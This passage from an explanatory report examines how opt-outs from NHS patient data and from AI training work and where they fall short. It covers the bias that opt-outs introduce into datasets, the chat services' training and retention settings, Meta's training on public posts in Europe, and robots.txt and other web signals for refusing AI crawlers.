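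The national data opt-out is narrower than either right. It works by checking a list before data is released, so it cannot change a trained model. The most practical promise a developer could make is to delete an objector's records from the stored data, leave them out of the next version of the model, and publish that version's release date. This is weaker than "we will delete your data", but a developer could keep it.

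### How opt-outs distort a dataset

Early opt-outs work better for the person who objects, but they also leave gaps. Imagine a population of a million people in two groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Opt-out rate | 4% | 14% | 5% |
| People who leave | 36,000 | 14,000 | 50,000 |
| People who stay | 864,000 | 86,000 | 950,000 |
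| Share of population | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Share of dataset | 90.9% | 9.1% | 100% |

Only 5% of people have opted out, but group B's share has fallen from 10% to about 9.1%. Analysts can correct this if they know how many people in each group opted out. They count each remaining member of group A as 1.04 people and each remaining member of group B as 1.16, which returns the shares to 90% and 10%.

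Illness is harder to correct for. Suppose that 50,000 of a million people opt out, and that 20% of them have some condition, compared with 10% of the people who stay. The dataset contains 95,000 cases among 950,000 people, or 10%. The true rate is 10.5%, because the people who left include another 10,000 cases. Removing 5% of the people has removed almost 10% of the cases.

Weighting by group does not help if the rate among those who stayed is 10% in both groups, because the missing cases are in records that nobody can look at. A bigger dataset does not help either. With 950,000 people, the margin of error from chance is about 0.06 percentage points, but the error from opt-outs is about eight times that, so a researcher would report a wrong number with a narrow margin of error.

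An AI model trained on this dataset would reproduce the error. It would estimate the average risk at about 10%, but the people who had opted out would still be patients, and their actual risk would be 20%. If their records showed why their risk was higher, for example because they were older, the model could account for some of the difference. Otherwise it would underestimate their risk.

### The measured gaps in England

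The real gaps in England are mostly smaller than in this example. *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) reports that 4.61% of black hospital outpatients, 2.87% of white outpatients and 1.91% of Asian outpatients had type 2 opt-outs. If a group made up 10% of the population, and 4.61% of its members opted out compared with 2.87% of everyone else, it would make up 9.8% of the dataset. Studies cited by Tazare and colleagues found that the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which leaves out people who have opted out, was broadly representative of the UK by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation up to May 2021.

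After the rush of opt-outs in June 2021, the opt-out rate was 6.37% among people in their thirties and 1.38% among children under ten. This difference matters more for some studies than others, such as studies of childbirth, which depend on the age group that opts out most. *National data opt out programme*, a study of maternity statistics, warns that opt-outs make information about services less reliable, and says the NHS should explain this to people deciding whether to opt out.

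Local gaps are much larger. In December 2017, according to Piel and colleagues, 188 practices had a type 2 rate above 10%, including 24 above 50%. It is unlikely that most patients of an ordinary practice each asked to opt out. Some practices were probably opting patients out by default, which would mean that part of the bias came from staff decisions. This could seriously affect research on small areas. Piel and colleagues cite studies of aircraft noise and heart disease, which compare neighbourhoods near an airport with those further away. If opt-outs cluster in some of those neighbourhoods, the study may miss a real risk or find a false one.

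Piel and colleagues found fewer opt-outs in the most deprived areas in 2017, while Tazare and colleagues found no clear pattern by deprivation in 2021. Both studies measured deprivation by the practice's address, which is a rough guide to where its patients live.

Losing records matters less than the distortion opt-outs cause, at least at present opt-out rates. Tazare and colleagues considered a hypothetical study of a rare cancer with an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in cases. That chance fell to 78% if 5% of people opted out at random, and to 71% if 20% did.

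Opt-outs can also create a false association between two unrelated conditions. In a simulation of ten million people, anxiety and a rare cancer were unrelated. The estimate was still correct when only one of the conditions affected opting out, but the data could show a false association when both did. A rough calculation suggests that the effect would often be small. If 5% of healthy people opted out, along with 15% of people with only one condition and 25% of people with both, the odds ratio among those who remained would be 0.986, where 1 means no association. That is within the margin of error even in a study of ten million people. The effect would become serious if people with both conditions opted out in much larger numbers.

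Nobody can check which of these situations applies, because the opt-out removes the information needed to check. Tazare and colleagues therefore think that researchers cannot measure or correct the bias with the data they have. Both studies are about conventional health research, so the effect on the accuracy of AI models is an inference from the same arithmetic. The NHS could partly remedy this by publishing more detailed totals, such as opt-out rates by age and ethnicity together, which would show more of the gaps without revealing who had opted out.

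### Broad and use-specific choices

Separate opt-outs for separate uses might keep more people in the data. Suppose that 30,000 of the 50,000 people who opted out in the example object only to commercial use. With a single opt-out, a university study loses all 50,000. With a separate opt-out for commercial use, it loses 20,000, or 2% of the population.

The same change could leave the companies with fewer people's records. Some people put up with commercial use because opting out would also remove them from medical research. If 60,000 of them took the new option, companies would lose 110,000 people, or 11%. Separate opt-outs may therefore keep more people in for popular uses and fewer for unpopular ones, which is arguably the purpose of offering a choice.

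In England, the evidence that more detailed choices would keep people from opting out comes from interviews with care.data objectors and the national engagement programme, and it covers only what people say they would do. The opt-out statistics cannot confirm it, because the national data opt-out is a single choice. A fair test would randomly assign areas to a broad or a detailed form and count how many people stayed in for each use.

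There is better evidence that the default matters. Powell, Bonnett and colleagues (2017), in *Using routinely recorded data in the UK to assess outcomes*, asked 470 people in a trial of epilepsy drugs to consent to the use of their routine records, and 98 (20.9%) did. These people had already volunteered for research. Some of the others may not have replied, but the study lost their records either way. It lost nearly four people in five, far more than any opt-out in England has removed.

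Opt-outs for particular uses also have to come before training. A data centre can prepare one extract for universities and another for companies, and leave different people out of each. A model trained on everyone's records can't be divided this way afterwards. Its developer would have to train a separate model for each set of permissions, or train one model on only the records of people who had agreed to all its possible uses.

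## Separate choices for using a service and for training AI

The direct use of a message to a chatbot is to produce a reply. The main secondary use is training, where the developer adds the conversation to the data for a later model. Most large chat services now let people use the chatbot without having their conversations used for training. They apply this choice before training, when an objection works best.

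### Defaults for consumers and businesses

For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to find out what each company did with consumers' chats. All six appeared to train on them by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chat window. They found no clear way to opt out at Amazon or Meta.

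Developers typically leave business customers' chats out of training unless the organisation opts in, but use consumers' chats unless they opt out. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system. To opt out, consumers have to find a setting, and often several documents as well. OpenAI's rules on chat data were spread over at least six documents. NHS England's most candid account of care.data was similarly hard to find.

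### Anthropic's 2025 change

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, was the only one of the six that required a consumer's explicit agreement before training on their chats. On 28 August it announced new terms in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). They covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions on those accounts, but not business, government or education customers, or software that uses Claude through the company's programming interface.

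New users made the choice when they signed up. Existing users saw a pop-up window that they could dismiss at first, but after a deadline they had to choose before they could go on using Claude. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records that the company moved this deadline from 28 September to 8 October. Users therefore had 41 days' notice, almost the same as patients had in the 2021 GP data scheme. Unlike the GP scheme's deadline, Anthropic's did not close the choice, and users can still change the setting at any time.

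Anthropic describes this as users choosing to allow training. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. The pop-up's design explains the disagreement. The Verge reported at the time that it had a large "Accept" button, with the training switch below in smaller type and already on. Users had to see the window before they could carry on, so it was a far better notice than the care.data leaflet, but anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading had agreed to training. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many people left the switch on, which would be the best evidence of how much the design mattered.

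The training choice also affects how long Anthropic can store chats. If a user allows training, the company may keep chats for up to five years in de-identified form. If not, it removes chats the user deletes from its systems within 30 days. A user who doesn't mind training but dislikes five years of storage can't allow training and keep the shorter limit.

The new terms apply only to new or resumed chats. The data Anthropic may use include the whole related conversation, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), so someone who reopens an old chat about an illness to ask one more question would presumably make all of it available. Material in connected services such as Google Drive is excluded unless the user copies it into the chat. "Incognito" chats are excluded whatever the setting.

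Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that if a user who allowed training on their chats later turns the setting off, Anthropic will not use their earlier or later chats for future training. The chats remain in training runs already under way and in finished models, which is unsurprising because unlearning works poorly. The promise would be more useful if Anthropic gave the dates of its training runs. Anthropic kept the choice when it revised its privacy policy in July 2026.

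### Settings in late 2026

The other large services offer a similar choice, but they differ in what the user gives up by taking it.

| Service | Training on personal accounts | What opting out costs the user | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Switch that users must confirm, first shown already on | Nothing listed | Up to 5 years with training on; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion |
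| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On by default | Nothing listed | Until the user deletes them; up to 30 days for temporary chats |
| Gemini (Google) | Tied to the setting that saves chat history | Chat history and some connected apps | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off; up to 3 years if a reviewer has read them |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | On by default, with exceptions by country and age | Nothing listed | 18 months by default |

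OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that users can turn off the main switch for model training, "Improve the model for everyone", and keep their chat history. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations once a user opts out.

Voice conversations have a separate control, and so does the extra context that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, collects from a user's working environment. Neither the main switch nor a request through OpenAI's privacy portal changes the Codex setting. When people use ChatGPT without signing in, their choice applies only to the browser in which they made it. A user who wants to keep all their data out of training therefore has to know which OpenAI products collect what. Patients had the same difficulty with the type 1 and type 2 opt-outs.

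According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a single setting, "Keep Activity", controls both whether the company saves chats to the user's history and whether it uses them to develop its services, including AI models. Turning it off stops both, disconnects Gemini from some other services, such as the user's Google Workspace files, and makes the task-running feature Gemini Spark unavailable. Even if an assistant needs a record of past tasks to work well, Google could keep that record without using it for training, as OpenAI does. Users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, keep all its features when they opt out of training.

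Google doesn't use the audio, video and shared screens from Gemini's live conversations for training unless the user opts in. Transcripts of those conversations fall under Keep Activity, so users must opt out to keep them from being used for training. Google relies on consent as its legal ground for using the recordings. For text it relies on "legitimate interests", a ground in European data protection law that lets an organisation use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the person, who then has a right to object.

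In *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024), Microsoft promised to wait at least 15 days after telling users of its Copilot chatbot about the opt-out before it trained on their data. It summed this up as "we will always ask first", although it was describing a notice followed by a right to object. Copilot now has one training switch for written conversations and another for spoken ones. Whatever their settings, Microsoft does not train on data from people who are not signed in, signed-in users under 18, or people using work accounts. It also excludes everyone in six countries, none of them in the EU: Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam.

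Opting out of training at Microsoft is much narrower than opting out of secondary use. Microsoft says it may still use the conversations of people who opt out for other product improvements and for advertising. Personalised ads have a separate setting. England's national data opt-out covers both research and planning, while a chat user's opt-out usually covers only training.

On 24 April 2026, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began training AI on what individual Copilot users type, accept and edit, unless they opt out. It carried over the objections of people who had already refused to let it collect data for product improvement, much as the NHS converted type 2 objections in 2018. GitHub says it does not use private code "at rest", meaning in storage, but it may train on private code that Copilot reads while the owner is working with it.

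### Safety review, feedback and business accounts

No developer lets users opt out of its safety checks. Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review, including to train the models that detect misuse. It keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. Google still uses chats, with human reviewers, to protect its users and the public when Keep Activity is off. Microsoft offers no opt-out from human review. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives selected users access for sensitive security work, even if the user has turned the main switch off.

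There is a good reason for this exception, since anyone planning a fraud could otherwise use the opt-out to avoid detection. Caldicott's 2016 model for NHS data included a similar exception. The weakness is that the company alone decides what the exception covers. Requests to HSCIC for identifiable data went through an outside advisory group, whereas a chat user whose harmless question triggered a filter may never find out that it did.

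Even after a user opts out of training, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer can send the entire conversation to the developer for training. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, and Google collects the last 24 hours of the user's chats along with the feedback. Most people could avoid this if they knew about it, but someone annoyed by a bad answer about a medical problem could easily share far more than they meant to.

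Business customers have a stronger position than consumers, as a dispute in 2026 showed. Some organisations had agreements under which Anthropic stored none of their prompts. From 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required 30 days' storage for its most capable models, on the grounds that some attacks show up only across hundreds of requests. Consumer plans were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their chats for safety purposes.

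Twelve weeks later Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). The data needed for safety monitoring would sit in cloud storage that the customer controls. More than 100 customers had helped to develop the system, and eligible ones could go back to zero storage on two of the models until it was ready. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The consultation was real and changed the design, but the people consulted were large buyers who could take their money elsewhere, and nothing comparable seems to have happened before the 2025 change for consumers.

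### Unpublished research shared with AI tools

Two disputes in 2026 raised a harder question about what happens to ideas that people type into AI tools. In September OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool, and the company says the prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its model, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

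The same month, Anthropic said that Claude had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a common gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

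Both denials may well be true. Researchers often reach the same result independently, and they also hear about unpublished work in conversation. But a privacy setting records only what the user allowed, so it can't prove what data went into a particular model. AI developers publish nothing like HSCIC's register of data releases, so a researcher who suspects a leak has to take the company's word.

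### Meta and public posts in Europe

Chat users at least know that a company receives what they type. Meta's plan for Europe also covered posts people had published on Facebook and Instagram, sometimes years before companies considered training chatbots on them.

Meta first announced the plan for the EU in 2024, relying on legitimate interests. Its objection form asked people to explain how the use of their data affected them. The campaign group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, and Meta paused the plan in June at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta in the EU. Meta resumed the plan in Britain that September with a simpler form. The Information Commissioner's Office said it would monitor the plan but had not given it regulatory approval.

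In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training AI in the EU as well, using adults' public posts and comments and people's conversations with its AI assistant, but not private messages between friends. Users got a notice in the app or by email with a link to the objection form, and Meta said it would honour every objection, including those from 2024. Training was to begin on 27 May, and anyone who objected after that could keep their posts out of future training only.

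A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. On 23 May the court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective way to pursue it with less data. The posts were already public, Meta had taken steps to remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private. The court ruled in urgent proceedings after a short examination, so its decision did not finally settle whether the training was lawful.

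The Irish regulator had reached a similar position two days earlier. It said Meta had improved its notices, made the form easier to use, given people longer to object and added protections such as filtering the data. It did not declare the training lawful, and asked Meta to report in October on how well the measures were working. Hamburg's data protection authority had been considering an emergency order for Germany, but after the ruling it dropped the idea in favour of a common European approach.

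Regulators got Meta to improve the notice and the form, but they did not change the default, which probably matters a great deal. In a survey of German users that noyb commissioned in 2025, only 7% wanted Meta to train AI on their data. The survey deserves some caution because noyb is a campaign group, and people who dislike a use in a poll often don't act on it, as the NHS figures suggest. Even so, the share of users who did not fill in a form must be far larger than 7%.

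The form also covers only what a user posts, and no redesign would extend it to what other people post about that user. If a woman objects and her sister publishes a photo of her with a caption about her illness, Meta may still use the sister's post. Someone with no account would not have received the notice.

### How robots.txt works

Most personal data in AI models probably came from the open web, where people have no account settings for opting out. Five of the six developers that King and colleagues studied acknowledge training on public web data. The main way to refuse is a text file called robots.txt. The engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and it became a formal internet standard in 2022.

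A website's owner puts a robots.txt file at the top level of the site. A crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, is supposed to fetch this file before anything else and follow the section that names it, or any section for all crawlers if none does. Each section lists the parts of the site that the crawler may or may not visit, and the most specific rule applies. Nothing enforces any of this. The standard states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", so a crawler can read a refusal and still collect the page.

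The robots.txt file was designed to control which crawlers visit a site, and it has no way to express what they may do with the pages. AI developers have worked around this by giving their crawlers different names for different jobs. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot for its search results, and ChatGPT-User to fetch a page that a user asks about. Anthropic has a similar set. A newspaper can therefore block GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. But it has to know each crawler's name, and a new crawler is allowed to collect everything until the newspaper adds it to the file.

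### Signals for search, AI answers and training

Several newer signals try to describe the use directly.

| Signal | Search results | AI answers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule against GPTBot | No effect | No effect | Refuses OpenAI's training crawler |
| Google-Extended | No effect | Covers Gemini's use of web pages in its answers, but not the AI summaries in Google Search | Refuses training of Gemini models |
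| Cloudflare's content signals | Separate yes or no | Separate yes or no | Separate yes or no |
| EU copyright reservation | Not its purpose | Disputed | Removes the legal permission for commercial mining |

Since 2023, site owners have been able to use the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to opt out of AI training by Google without disappearing from its search results. No crawler uses that name, so Google's ordinary crawler collects the pages either way, and Google then applies the owner's choice internally. Owners can't verify that Google has followed their choice, because the visits look the same in their logs.

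Google did not apply this control to AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, because it treated them as part of Search. Publishers that wanted to stay out of the summaries also had to restrict how their pages appeared in ordinary results. In January 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed making Google offer publishers a separate choice. The publishers' complaint is the same one care.data objectors made about an all-or-nothing opt-out, though publishers worry more about losing readers and income than about privacy.

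In September 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, added three separate signals to robots.txt: one for search, one for feeding a page to a model to produce an answer, and one for training. For the 3.8 million domains that let Cloudflare manage the file, it set search to yes and training to no, and left AI answers blank. Cloudflare thus chose the default for millions of site owners, most of whom had probably never considered the question. It made training opt-in, whereas chat services mostly made it opt-out.

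The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in 2025 to agree a common vocabulary for AI preferences. Its drafts would let owners state a preference in robots.txt or in the information that a server sends with each file. The group missed its first target of August 2025. Search is hard to separate from AI answers now that search engines write answers, much as the NHS has found it hard to separate care from planning.

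European copyright law gives some of these signals legal force. A 2019 directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access to them, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. Scientific research organisations can mine works despite a reservation. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to follow robots.txt, but Meta refused to sign.

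A reservation protects copyright, which the person described in a text rarely owns. If a local newspaper reports on someone's court case, only the newspaper can reserve rights in the article, because the defendant doesn't hold the copyright.

### Use and compliance

When Cloudflare checked the 10,000 most popular domains on its network in mid-2025, only about 37% had a robots.txt file, and fewer than 8% used one to refuse GPTBot. It is hard to tell whether owners who don't refuse are consenting, because some want AI systems to read their pages and others have never heard of the file.

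Bots don't consistently obey robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tracked 130 self-declared bots on a university's websites over 40 days while changing the rules in the file. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that charges AI developers for access to websites, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit profits if publishers worry about scraping, so the academic study is the better evidence, but both found that some bots ignore the rules. Crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers are much harder to count.

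Part of the disagreement is about what robots.txt covers. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to reach pages whose owners had refused it access. Perplexity denied this, said Cloudflare had wrongly attributed another service's traffic to it, and argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling. OpenAI similarly says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person has asked for the page. The argument has some force, since the fetch can be seen as a direct use, like a browser opening a link. But it also suits the companies, and an owner who loses the visit may care little whether the page went into an answer or a training set.

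### Differences from patient records

The comparison with care.data is least useful for the open web, because web pages have no equivalent of an NHS number to match against a list of objections. People appear on them under names that thousands of others share, under nicknames, or in descriptions that their neighbours would recognise. A developer who wanted to honour one person's objection would have to collect more information about that person to find every page about them.

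Chat accounts are closer to patient records, since the login can serve as the identifier. But the login identifies only the account holder. People also ask chatbots about their children, patients, colleagues and former partners, who have no control over the account's training setting. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that web data may include personal information and that people can object or ask for deletion, but warns that these rights are limited and complex to apply to a training dataset.

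The person who decides is also different, since on the web the site owner chooses for everyone the site describes. A GP practice had a comparable power as data controller, but it also owed its patients a duty of confidence. A forum or newspaper usually owes the people on its pages much less and may have a reason to allow training, as Reddit did when it licensed its users' posts to Google. An owner can also block all AI crawlers and so exclude the writing of people who would have been happy to contribute. A refusal covers only one site, so text copied to another site may still end up in the training data.

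Someone who dislikes a chatbot's terms can switch to another in minutes, while patients in England have no comparable alternative to the NHS. The ability to switch should put more pressure on companies, and it clearly did with Anthropic's business customers, but the pressure from ordinary users is weaker. The six developers King and colleagues studied have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market by some estimates, and all of them train on consumers' chats by default, so switching between them mostly means finding a different opt-out setting. People who leave Facebook lose their contacts there. Closing an account doesn't remove anyone from a web crawler's data, and many of the people in that data never had an account.
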